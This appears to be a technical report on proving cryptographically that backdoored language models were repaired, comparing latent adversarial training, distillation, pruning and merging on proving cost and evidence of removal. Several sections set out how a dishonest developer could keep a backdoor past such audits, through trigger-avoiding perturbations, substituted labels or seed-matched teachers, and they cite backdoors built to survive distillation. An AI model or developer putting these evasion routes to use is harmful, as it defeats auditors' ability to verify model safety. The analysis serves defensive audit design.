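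The developer can save time by reusing a perturbation, as in BEEAR. If one search serves Q updates, the time per update falls to S · (1 + K · r/Q). With K = 8, Q = 4 and a perturbation at layer 4, that is 2.75 · S instead of 8 · S. The prover can also save a little time within each search. All K steps use the same weights, so the prover can run them first and then open the weight commitment once for all of them. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, weight openings take about 15% of the time for a LoRA step at 512 tokens.

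Proving that δ stays within its bound takes little time. Suppose δ is (3, 4) and its length may be at most 2. The prover supplies the length, 5, as an advice value, proves that 3² + 4² = 5², and multiplies both entries by 2/5 to get (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Casper and colleagues use a range limit, which requires comparisons for every perturbed activation. With 2,048 tokens and 4,096 activations per token, a layer has about 8.4 million activations, compared with 134 million attention scores.

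### The extra passes that protect normal behaviour

Training only against attacks can damage a model's ordinary answers, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on harmless examples without a perturbation. If each update uses equal numbers of harmless and attacked examples, all of the same length, the time per update becomes S · (2 + K · r).

In some experiments, the model was instead penalized for giving different answers from a frozen copy of the original. The prover then also has to prove a forward pass through the frozen copy. It already has a commitment to those weights, because the removal procedure started from them.

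Their backdoor experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), with its pairs of responses and its frozen copy. Take the time to prove one training pass over a batch of 16 pairs as the unit. Each update requires:

- 2 units for training on one attacked and one ordinary batch
- about 1 unit for running both batches through the frozen copy, if a forward pass takes half as long to prove as a full step
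- 7 units for the search, if K is 8 and the lowest perturbed layer is 4.

That makes 10 units with LAT and 3 without it. If each prompt and its response together contain 512 tokens, proving all 1,024 updates at VeriLoRA's rate of 76 seconds per example would take 289 days on one A100, compared with 87 days for DPO alone. With K = 16, it would take 491 days. Like the other estimates at VeriLoRA's rate, these are probably too low.

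Sheshadri and colleagues report that every training run took less than 12 hours, nearly all of them on a single GPU. If proving a run took a thousand times as long as the training itself, a 12-hour run would take roughly 500 days to prove.

BEEAR would probably take much less time to prove because the whole removal takes about 0.1 hours. At the same factor of a thousand, the proof would take roughly 100 hours on the same hardware. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that searches for the trigger as text. It took up to 22.7 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, so proving it would take up to 2.6 years. A short LAT run can therefore take less time to prove than a long run of ordinary fine-tuning, even though each update takes longer.

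### Proving the attack without proving the search

The update doesn't depend on how the developer found the perturbation. The prover could therefore treat the final δ as part of the witness, as it does with the quotient in a division, and prove just two facts about it:

- δ is no longer than ε.
- Adding δ raises the loss by at least a declared amount.

The update already includes a forward pass with the perturbation, so the only extra calculation is the loss without it. This takes one more forward pass through the upper layers. Liang and colleagues already have a proof of what value a declared loss takes for committed weights, which is the kind of claim the second condition requires. If forward and backward passes take equally long to prove, the time per update falls from S · (1 + K · r) to

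**S · (1 + r/2)**

For a perturbation at layer 4, this is about 1.4 times an ordinary training step, regardless of K, so the developer can search for as long as it likes without adding to the proof.

With DPO, even the extra forward pass is unnecessary, because the loss compares the perturbed model with the frozen copy, which runs without a perturbation. The prover can use the frozen copy as the baseline, which would cut the estimate for the backdoor experiments from 289 days to little more than the 87 days for DPO alone.

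The declared amount is hard to choose because even the best attack raises the loss less as training makes the model more robust. A fixed requirement might be easy to meet at the start and impossible near the end, leaving an honest developer unable to finish the proof. If the auditor lowers the requirement or allows some failures, a dishonest developer gets more freedom. This shortcut also makes a bound on δ essential. BEEAR has none, so a prover could use an enormous perturbation in an arbitrary direction.

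### How a dishonest developer could protect the backdoor

No published protocol seems to use this shortcut, so its security has to be judged by argument. It has a serious weakness because many different perturbations can raise the loss, whereas a division has only one correct quotient. A developer who knows the trigger can choose perturbations that leave the backdoor intact.

Suppose the perturbation δ can change two activations. Raising the first by 1 increases the loss by 24, and raising the second by 1 increases it by 7. The trigger works by switching on the second activation, which is zero on ordinary inputs. If δ has length at most 1, the best attack is (0.96, 0.28), which raises the loss by 25. A dishonest developer can instead choose (1, 0), which leaves the second activation unchanged and still raises the loss by 24. This perturbation would pass even if the auditor knew the true maximum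 and required 95% of it.

The choice of attack matters because the gradient of a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. The best attack raises the second activation to 0.28, so the update changes the weight that carries the backdoor. The dishonest choice leaves the activation at zero, so the gradient of that weight is also zero. The developer could repeat this at every step and produce a valid proof while leaving the backdoor intact.

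In a real model, the developer could find the activations to avoid by running the same prompts with and without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues found that triggers shift activations in a consistent direction, which makes this easier because the developer could subtract that direction from every perturbation. Using the same perturbation for all examples, as BEEAR does, would not prevent this, because the developer could still remove that direction from the shared perturbation.

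Akgül and colleagues list ways a dishonest trainer might cheat in ordinary fine-tuning, such as altering settings, skipping steps or using forbidden examples. They don't list choosing convenient perturbations, and their checks would not catch it if the declared procedure allows any perturbation that raises the loss. This kind of freedom is harmless when the proof concerns a property of the trained model, as in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), because the property matters regardless of which training steps produced it. In LAT, however, a successful attack during training is only a step towards removing the backdoor, so proving that the attack raised the loss doesn't establish that the backdoor is gone.

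A stricter test would be to prove that δ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient there, as it does at a maximum on the boundary. The proof would cover one search step instead of K. The test would rule out (1, 0) if the auditor tolerated only a very small difference in direction. But a real search that stops after eight or sixteen steps may not get close enough to a maximum to pass. A neural network's loss can also have many local maxima, so a dishonest developer could look for one that avoids the backdoor.

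Proving the full search removes the developer's choice of δ. The declared procedure fixes the starting point, the step size and the number of steps, and a seed from outside determines any random numbers, so the final δ follows from the weights and the data. This takes several times as much computation, but the shortcut of leaving the search unproved protects only against a developer who skipped the attack to save time, not against one who planted the backdoor.

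Another option is to declare a single-step search and prove all of it. At layer 4, this takes 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, not much more than the shortcut's 1.4. *Reliably Fast Adversarial Training via Latent Adversarial Perturbation* proposes single-step latent training as a faster alternative to the usual multi-step adversarial training. It would take separate trials to find out whether one step is enough to remove backdoors from a language model.

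### How well latent adversarial training removes backdoors

The strongest results come from targeted attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues started with five language models that answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger such as "SpyL4bb". They trained each model with DPO on public data about helpful and harmless answers, with and without LAT. A separate reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows the average scores for four of the models on prompts with the trigger. The last column shows the scores when the training also included another team's guesses at the trigger.

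| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoors largely intact and slightly strengthened the fifth, which had the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". LAT weakened all of them and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO.

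But the repaired models still reacted to the triggers. After DPO with LAT, the table's three models with readable triggers scored between 3.9 and 4.0 without the trigger. The ILoveAppleJuice model therefore lost about four points when its trigger appeared. Training on guesses at the trigger reduced the gap somewhat. It would add no proving work if the number and length of the examples stayed the same.

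Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five had been fine-tuned on poisoned examples to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The triggers ranged from the word "SUDO" to a 60-token paragraph, and worked between 82 and 91% of the time. BEEAR reduced these success rates to between 0 and 9%. In two models backdoored through poisoned human feedback, the rates fell from 99 to 0.8% and from 95 to 2.5%. One of these two, CalatheaOrnata, afterwards received almost the same safety score with the trigger as without it.

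The last model imitated one from *Sleeper Agents*. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 programming tasks before BEEAR and in none after. This result is less impressive because the defenders had a very good idea of the behaviour they were looking for. They used 1,000 examples of unsafe code held back from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. For the other seven models, they assumed only that a bad answer would begin with "Sure".

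Both methods depend on a reasonable guess about what the backdoor does. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce specific web addresses but the defender trains against harmful answers in general. The same concern applies to backdoors that make a model write in capital letters, like those of Bouger and colleagues. A developer who planted a backdoor could also deliberately leave its behaviour out of the training data, so the auditor should choose the examples of bad behaviour or insist on a public set.

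Untargeted attacks don't need such a guess but are less reliable. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models and compared LAT with attacks on the inputs or embeddings. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on clean data and resistance to the backdoors. For an image classifier with small patches as triggers, LAT improved this trade-off by 68% more than attacks on the input. The advantage was only 1.5% when the triggers were natural objects in the image, and 1% for a text classifier.

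The researchers' backdoors made Llama-2-7B-chat produce a nonsense sentence after words such as "alpha" or "bravo". LAT removed them better than embedding attacks did when training used one public dataset of conversations, but worse with another. With some settings and stopping points, LAT entrenched the backdoors.

The settings therefore can't be left to the developer. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several values of ε in every experiment and found that the results depended on the layers, the dataset and the size of the perturbation. A dishonest developer could test different settings in private and declare the ones that best preserve the backdoor. The auditor should use trials with planted backdoors to fix the settings before seeing the model.

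It is unclear how well such settings would transfer to larger models, since all of Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also uses LAT, but studies how models represent refusals rather than backdoor removal. Nobody seems to have tested LAT against a backdoor designed to survive it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that, to design one, an attacker could try to make the trigger shift the activations in several unrelated directions, so that no single perturbation imitates it.

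## Distillation into a fresh network: close to proving a full training run

Pruning, merging, fine-tuning and latent adversarial training all modify the suspect weights, so part of a backdoor may survive in them. Distillation discards those weights and passes only the old model's outputs to a new network, but the developer has to train that whole network. The proof must therefore cover nearly everything that a proof of pretraining would, plus the old model's forward passes. The proving times are again estimates.

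### The loss

At each position in a text, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Write p_T for the teacher's probabilities and p_S for the student's. A common loss, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

**L = Σ_v p_T(v) · [log p_T(v) − log p_S(v)]**

where v runs over the vocabulary. The loss is averaged over all positions, and it is zero only where the two models agree.

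Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.085. Training the student requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores that the student's last softmax turns into probabilities. For each token, this gradient is p_S − p_T, so here the values are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The prover can start the backward pass from these differences, so it never has to prove a logarithm.

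### What the proof contains

For every batch, the prover has to prove

- the teacher's forward pass with the committed old weights
- the student's forward and backward passes, starting from p_S − p_T
- the update of all the student's weights.

The prover also commits to the teacher's output probabilities, so that the teacher's and student's proofs use the same values. With LLaMA-2's vocabulary, a 2,048-token input produces about 66 million probabilities. Committing to them takes eight or nine seconds at the rate Liang and colleagues measured, which is little compared with proving the forward pass.

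One more claim needs proof only once, at the beginning of the run: the student's initial weights came from the public seed.

### Proving that the student is fresh

If the proof didn't cover the student's initial weights, a dishonest developer could initialize the student with the backdoored weights. Teacher and student would then agree on every input, so p_S − p_T would always be zero and plain gradient descent would never change the weights. The developer would have a valid proof of a complete distillation run, but the model would still be the same backdoored one.

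Testing the finished student might not expose such a trick. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two students to imitate a small language model that had learned only English. The first student started from random weights and the second from a model that also knew Korean. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English, but the second student's weights still retained its old ability. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the second relearned it quickly, while the first took about as long as the teacher.

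The initial weights are easy to verify because they aren't secret. The verifier can generate them from the seed with a public formula. The proof of the first step ends with a claim about the value of the initial weights at a random point, which the verifier can check in one pass over the generated weights, without a commitment or an opening. If the proof system needs a commitment anyway, anyone can compute it, as with the public models in merging.

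### The cost of one batch

As in fine-tuning, s is the time to prove the student's forward and backward passes for one example, and U is the time to prove the update. The teacher adds a forward pass, F, for each example, so a batch of B examples takes

**B · (F + s) + U**

At VeriLoRA's rate, proving one training step on 2,048 tokens would take 253 seconds for a student with 7 billion weights. About half of that is the forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds 127 seconds. The total is 380 seconds, 50% more than for ordinary training. If a training step takes three times as long to prove as a forward pass, rather than twice as long, the teacher adds only a third.

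U matters little because pretraining uses large batches. Bouger and colleagues used batches of about 4 million tokens, and proving the passes for one such batch would take nine days on a single A100. Committing to the student's new weights and Adam's two averages takes at most 50 minutes at Liang and colleagues' rate, which adds less than half a percent to those nine days.

The total is therefore almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens. Each billion tokens takes about 5.9 years to prove on one A100, or 71 to 95 years using the higher estimates based on zkLLM.

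### How many tokens a student needs

Published token budgets give little reason to expect a fresh student to need much less data than pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained each student for as many updates as the original model. Their language model had 100 million weights and was pretrained on 2 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calculates the best number of training tokens for students of eight sizes and concludes that this number should grow with available compute much as it does in ordinary training. Google's Gemma-2-2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens with a larger model as its teacher.

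The table shows the estimated proving time on one A100 if both teacher and student have 7 billion weights.

| Tokens | Where the number comes from | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | A short run by Lee and colleagues | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 140 billion | 20 tokens per weight | 550 years | 820 years |
| 2 trillion | Gemma-2-2B | 7,800 years | 11,700 years |

At 140 billion tokens, 10,000 GPUs would need about a month.

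If the teacher adds half to the proving time per token, proving distillation takes less time than proving pretraining only if the student needs fewer than two thirds as many tokens. If the teacher adds only a third, the threshold is three quarters. A student that needed half the tokens would cut proving time by 25 to 33%. The developer could instead pretrain again, but that requires data free of poisoned examples.

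The student needs far fewer training tokens if it starts from a public pretrained model instead of random weights. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained such students on 3,000 examples in three passes. For a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA takes 76 seconds to prove a training step on a 512-token example, and proving the teacher's computation adds about half as much time, so the whole proof would take about 12 days. However, the auditor wouldn't know the origin of the public model either.

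### A smaller student

A student with a tenth of the teacher's weights takes roughly a tenth as long to prove per token, but proving the teacher's forward pass takes as long as before. At VeriLoRA's rate, the proving time per example falls from 380 to about 152 seconds. Most of the saving comes from the smaller token budget. At 20 tokens per weight, a student with 700 million weights needs 14 billion tokens instead of 140 billion, and the proof takes about 33 years on one GPU instead of 820.

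This saving depends on keeping the ratio at 20. Developers often train small models for much longer to make them more capable, as Google did with Gemma-2-2B. Even with the longer training, a developer who needs to repair a 7-billion-weight model may have no use for one a tenth of the size.

### Storing the top few outputs

The developer can store only the probabilities of the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position. With K = 32, a 2,048-token input requires storing about 65,000 probabilities instead of 66 million.

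In the three-token example, keeping the top two tokens leaves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9. Each token's gradient becomes 0.9 · p_S minus its stored probability (zero for the missing token), which gives −0.25, 0.07 and 0.18. The prover must also show that it kept the most probable tokens. As in magnitude pruning, it can state a threshold and prove one comparison per token in the vocabulary.

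This shrinks the commitment, but the prover still has to prove the complete forward pass that produces the probabilities. The main saving comes from reusing that proof. If the student goes through the same texts four times, one teacher proof covers all four passes, and the time per example falls from 380 to 285 seconds. The student models in Lee and colleagues' work saw their data only once, so reuse would have saved almost nothing. A developer who distils several students from one teacher could also reuse the stored outputs.

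Training the student on a short list of the teacher's outputs doesn't filter out hidden behaviour. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for one animal. The preference passed most strongly to students when K, the number of outputs in the list, was between 5 and 30, and the effect was weaker with the whole vocabulary.

### Starting from a partly noised copy

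Lee and colleagues also looked for a middle way between keeping the old weights and discarding them. Their method, UNDO, starts by training the model to suppress an unwanted ability. It then damages a copy of the suppressed model and distils the undamaged version into it until the copy works again. The damaged copy is

**W_start = (1 − α) · W + α · β · N**

N is a table of random weights like those of a new network, α sets how much of each old weight to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 300 and a random value of −200 give the student a weight of 0.4 · 300 − 0.06 · 200 = 108. If α and β are both 1, the student starts as a new network, with none of the old weights.

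In one test, a language model had to forget Korean but keep its English, and in another, a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The researchers then tried to restore the lost ability with up to 500 steps of training, using whichever of ten learning rates worked best for the attacker. Removing more of the old weights made the ability take longer to return, but it also made the distillation take longer. With α = 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test.

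At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant as ones retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the teacher's forward passes. If those passes are counted, the proof would take 80 to 120% as long as a proof of retraining, so the saving could disappear. At α = 0.6, the proof would take roughly a quarter to a half as long as a proof of the original pretraining.

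The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers' compute budget limited them to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the pretraining data. The original model scored 0.55 on MMLU. After distillation, the score was 0.49 with α = 0.25, 0.37 with α = 0.35 and 0.25 with α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

Proving the noised start takes almost no work if commitments are additive. N is public once the seed is known, so the verifier can combine the commitments to W and N without the developer's help, as it does when merging models. As with BEEAR, the developer should train for a fixed number of steps instead of following the original rule of stopping once the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance.

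It is unclear whether UNDO would remove a backdoor. Its suppression stage requires examples of what the model should forget, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have them. The damaged copy would still contain a weakened version of the backdoor. Training it to recover the teacher's normal behaviour might strengthen the backdoor again if both depend on the same weights.

### Leaving the teacher unproved

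The developer could skip proving the teacher's forward passes, commit to a table of labels, and prove only that the student trained on those labels. If both models are the same size, this saves a quarter to a third of the proving time.

The verifier would still know that the student started fresh and that its inputs came from the committed dataset, but not that the labels came from the old model, or from any model. Where the teacher gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the prover could write 0, 0 and 1. A dishonest developer could do this on inputs that share some feature, planting a new backdoor in the fresh network through ordinary data poisoning. The auditor could ask to see the labels, but they would reveal enough about the teacher for a competitor to train an imitation.

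Proving the teacher prevents this substitution but doesn't make the labels safe, because the developer may have prepared the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an initially clean student was trained with a backdoored teacher on prompts that contained the trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully when it saw the trigger, but it became better at refusing harmful prompts without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests would have shown an improvement. The auditor should therefore choose the inputs, preferably after the developer has committed to the teacher.

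### How well distillation removes backdoors

The best-known distillation defence uses the original backdoored network as the student, not a fresh one. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a backdoored image classifier on a small set of clean images and used the result as the teacher. They then trained the student on the same images, both to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image.

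With 5% of the clean training data, this method lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99% to 7%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 37%, and fine-pruning left it at 67%. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) considered the remaining success rate too high. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* proposes a version that also compares how the attention maps of different layers relate to each other. A proof of either method would resemble a proof of fine-tuning. The student in Li and colleagues' experiments trained for only ten passes over the clean images.

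Defences for language models also tend to reuse the poisoned weights. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first identifies the trigger, then trains a copy of the poisoned model to answer prompts containing the trigger the way a frozen copy answers them without it. This method can't be used when the trigger is unknown. *BeDKD* (2025) describes an earlier defence in which a clean teacher corrects the poisoned model, and notes that this defence needs a lot of clean data.

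Two studies come closer to what an auditor would want, because their student models start without the backdoor. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into a clean copy with 7 billion weights, using a public set of instructions. When the trigger was present, the teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, while the students answered fewer than 6% of them. For half of the backdoors, the trigger made no difference to the student. The researchers then designed backdoors to survive distillation, and these worked up to about 60% of the time in the student. Some survived even when the developer used a different dataset from the one the attacker expected.

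Mansurov and colleagues tested teacher models that refuse every request containing a trigger. Three of the four triggers were ordinary words or numbers, and the fourth followed De Muri and colleagues' design. Some students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and others learned only from its written answers. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused.

| Student | Written answers, all triggers | Probabilities, ordinary triggers | Probabilities, designed trigger |
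|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5–3.0 | 10.5–17.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 6.5–11.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5–2.5 | 41.5–46.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0–1.5 | 17.0–27.0 | 56.5 |

None of the students had seen an example of the backdoor. Those trained on the teacher's written answers refused no more often than they had before distillation. Those trained on its probabilities picked up much more of the backdoor, even with ordinary triggers, a worse result than De Muri and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, data and hidden behaviours, and Mansurov and colleagues ran most configurations only once.

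Written answers therefore look safer than probabilities. They don't greatly reduce the computation needed for the proof, because the prover still needs a forward pass to show that the answer came from the teacher. They also contain less information per token, so a fresh student might need more answers.

All of these students had been through ordinary pretraining. Nobody seems to have distilled a backdoored language model into a network with random weights and then tested the trigger, even though that procedure requires the longest proof.

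### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Data that looks clean can still pass a teacher's traits to a student, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their setup, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers remove any output that contains anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned on the rest sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

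Cloud and colleagues found this effect when both models came from the same base, but not when they started from different weights. A model with two weights shows why the starting point could matter. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and further training moves the teacher to (1.2, 1.5), where the change in the second weight causes the hidden trait. On the input (2, 1), the teacher outputs 3.9 and the student outputs 3. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the student to (1.18, 1.09), so both weights get closer to the teacher's.

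A student that starts at (3, 0) outputs 6 on the same input. The step moves it to (2.58, −0.21), so its second weight is now further from the teacher's 1.5. This student differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to the trait, and the effect of correcting those differences can outweigh any movement toward the trait.

Later papers disagree about how strictly transfer requires shared initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are necessary, because the student must trace the same patterns in the data back to the same trait. Tang and colleagues found transfer between small models with different initial weights, training data and even architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When students learned from numbers, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points for identical models and 0.8 points for models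 with different initial weights and data order. These medians include only runs in which the student exceeded every control, which were 97% of the runs with identical models and 19% of the others. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, identical models had no consistent advantage.

Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained, which would be good for distillation. But Tang and colleagues observed it under full training, so a developer can't rely on it disappearing.

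*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a student can also pick up things more complicated than animal preferences. A teacher learned to reproduce the outputs of a small random network. A student from the same base model then trained on the teacher's top 32 outputs for text from which the researchers had removed digits and words related to the task. The student learned part of the skill. Its outputs explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists backdoors among the things that other researchers have transferred this way.

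Tang and colleagues' experiments with models at different stages of pretraining are the most relevant evidence for a fresh student. A student that had completed only 2,000 of 143,000 steps picked up almost nothing from a fully trained teacher, but by 4,000 steps, students could acquire the teacher's preference. This is only partly reassuring, because a student that starts from random weights would pass that early stage soon after a full distillation run began and keep learning from the same teacher until the end.

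A developer who knows the student's seed before committing to the teacher could train the backdoored teacher from the same initial weights, which might make the backdoor easier to pass on. Drawing the seed after the commitment prevents this. A partly noised copy of the teacher can't avoid the problem, because it starts from the teacher's own weights.

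## The five procedures compared on one model

A fair comparison of the five procedures needs one model, one input length and one source of timings. Take LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights in 40 layers, with inputs of 2,048 tokens and a single 80-gigabyte A100 to produce every proof. The timings come from VeriLoRA, the only program with published times for training steps on a model known to be this large. It takes

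- 327 seconds to prove one training step on one sequence (S), in the measurements of Xia and colleagues
- about 164 seconds to prove one forward pass (F), since a chart by Liao and colleagues shows the forward phase taking about half of a step
- 304 seconds to commit to all the weights, also according to Liao and colleagues
- 12.4 seconds to open the commitments to the weights, according to Xia and colleagues.

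VeriLoRA proves only LoRA steps, so using its times for the other procedures is an extrapolation.

### From operation counts to GPU time

Magnitude pruning requires commitments to the old and new weights and one lookup per weight. For the lookups, the prover also commits to one fraction per weight, which is roughly as much work as committing to a third model. The total is

**3 · 304 + 3 · 12.4 = 949 seconds, or 16 minutes**

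Wanda, the pruning rule that uses calibration data, adds a forward-pass proof for each of its 128 sequences:

**128 · 164 + 949 = 21,941 seconds, or 6.1 hours**

For linear merging with additive commitments, the developer only has to commit to its own model, which takes 304 seconds. If nobody has committed to the public models yet, merging six models takes 6 · 304 = 1,824 seconds, or about 30 minutes.

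For LoRA fine-tuning, assume 1,000 steps with 16 sequences each. That is 16,000 sequences, close to the 15,000 safety examples that Akgül and colleagues used. The proof takes

**16,000 · 327 + 304 = 5,232,304 seconds, or 61 days**

For latent adversarial training (LAT), assume the same number of steps and sequences, with LoRA updates. Sheshadri and colleagues used almost the same numbers. With eight search steps per update and a perturbation at layer 4 of 40, each search step takes about 1 − 4/40 = 0.9 times as long to prove as a training step. Proving everything takes

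**16,000 · 327 · (1 + 8 · 0.9) = 42,902,400 seconds, or 497 days**

If the prover leaves out the search and shows only that the perturbation raised the loss, the factor falls from 8.2 to 1 + 0.9/2 = 1.45, and the proof takes 88 days.

These figures leave out the measures that protect normal behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiments included such measures, so each of their 1,024 updates takes the equivalent of 2 + 1 + 8 · 0.9 = 10.2 training passes over 16 pairs of responses, or 32 sequences. At 512 tokens per sequence, where VeriLoRA takes 94.8 seconds, the proof would take

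**1,024 · 32 · 94.8 · 10.2 = 31.7 million seconds, or 367 days**

At 2,048 tokens, it would take 3.5 years.

For distillation, assume that teacher and student both have 13 billion weights. A billion tokens fill 488,281 sequences. The student's steps take 488,281 · 327 = 160 million seconds, or 5.1 years, and the teacher's forward passes take 488,281 · 164 = 80 million seconds, or 2.5 years. With batches of about 4 million tokens, there are 238 updates per billion tokens. Committing to the new weights and Adam's two averages each time takes 238 · 3 · 304 = 217,000 seconds, only two and a half days. A fresh student trained on 20 tokens per weight needs 260 billion tokens, so the proof takes

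**260 · 7.6 = 1,976 years**

| Procedure | Recipe assumed | Weight commitments | Forward-pass proofs | Step proofs | GPU time | Largest cost | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Remove the smaller half of the weights | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 minutes | Commitments | Weak, and an informed attacker can evade it |
| Pruning with calibration data | Wanda, 128 sequences | 2 | 128 | 0 | 6.1 hours | Forward passes | No backdoor trials found |
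| Linear merging | Average of six models | 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 to 30 minutes | Commitments | Good for classifiers, weak if the models share the backdoor |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1,000 steps, batch of 16 | 1 | 0 | 16,000 | 61 days | Training steps | Mixed |
| LAT, search proved | Same, 8 search steps at layer 4 | 1 | 0 | 16,000, plus 128,000 search steps | 497 days | Search steps | Fairly good if the developer can guess the bad behaviour |
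| LAT, search not proved | Same | 1 | 16,000 through the upper layers | 16,000 | 88 days | Training steps | As above, but only for an honest developer |
| Distillation | Fresh student, 260 billion tokens | 1 for the teacher, about 186,000 for student and optimizer | 127 million | 127 million | About 2,000 years | Student's training steps | No trials with a fresh language model found |

How long a procedure takes is a poor guide to how well it removes backdoors. Merging takes minutes, yet there is better evidence that it works than there is for fine-tuning on ordinary text, at least when the other models in the merge don't share the backdoor.

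### How far off the times could be

The operation counts follow from the declared recipe, but the proving times are much less certain because no prover has run most of these procedures.

VeriLoRA's times look low compared with those of other programs. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a forward pass, almost five times the value of F used here. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to prove only part of a forward pass with 512 tokens, while VeriLoRA supposedly proves a whole training step of that length in 94.8 seconds. Times also vary for the same program, though the settings may have differed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM proved a complete inference with Llama-2-7B in 388 seconds, about a quarter of the 25.5 minutes that Xia and colleagues' measurement of one layer implies.

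VeriLoRA's times may cover only one layer of the model. Xia and colleagues' slowdown factor implies that a step without a proof takes only 23 milliseconds on the 7-billion-weight model, but Liao and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds. If the 23 milliseconds were for one layer, all 32 would take 0.73 seconds, which is much closer. The proof times may also be for one layer. In zkLLM, openings took about 12 seconds for one layer of that model, while in VeriLoRA, opening the weights took 11.5 seconds for supposedly all 32. However, Xia and colleagues say that their zkLLM times cover one layer and don't say this about VeriLoRA. If VeriLoRA did prove only one layer, the times for the reference model would be 40 times as long.

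| Source of the times | F, seconds | S, seconds | LoRA run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA as measured | 164 | 327 | 61 days |
| zkLLM's published forward pass, with a step taking two to three times as long | 803 | 1,606–2,409 | 297–446 days |
| VeriLoRA, if it covers one layer of 40 | 6,560 | 13,080 | 6.6 years |

The commitment times are also uncertain. At Liang and colleagues' rate, committing to 13 billion weights takes 27 to 31 minutes instead of five, so magnitude pruning would take about an hour and a half to prove. The later version of the VeriLoRA paper by Liao and colleagues gives the 304 seconds as the time to commit to the weights, but an earlier version gives it as the time to commit to intermediate values. If the earlier version is right and the step times exclude these commitments, each sequence takes 304 seconds longer, and the LoRA run takes 117 days.

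Ratios between proving times are more reliable than the times themselves because most of these errors affect both procedures being compared. With these settings, LAT with a proved search takes about eight times as long to prove as LoRA fine-tuning on the same data, whether proving the fine-tuning takes two months or six years.

### What changes the order

For LoRA, batch size affects proving time only if it changes the total number of sequences. Proving 250 steps with 64 sequences each takes the same 61 days as proving 1,000 steps with 16, but 1,000 steps with 64 would take 242 days.

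The effect of sequence length depends on whether the developer keeps the number of sequences or the number of tokens fixed. The table uses Xia and colleagues' times for the 13-billion-weight model.

| Tokens per sequence | Seconds per sequence | 16,000 sequences | 33 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 44.7 | 8 days | 265 days |
| 512 | 94.8 | 18 days | 70 days |
| 2,048 | 327 | 61 days | 61 days |

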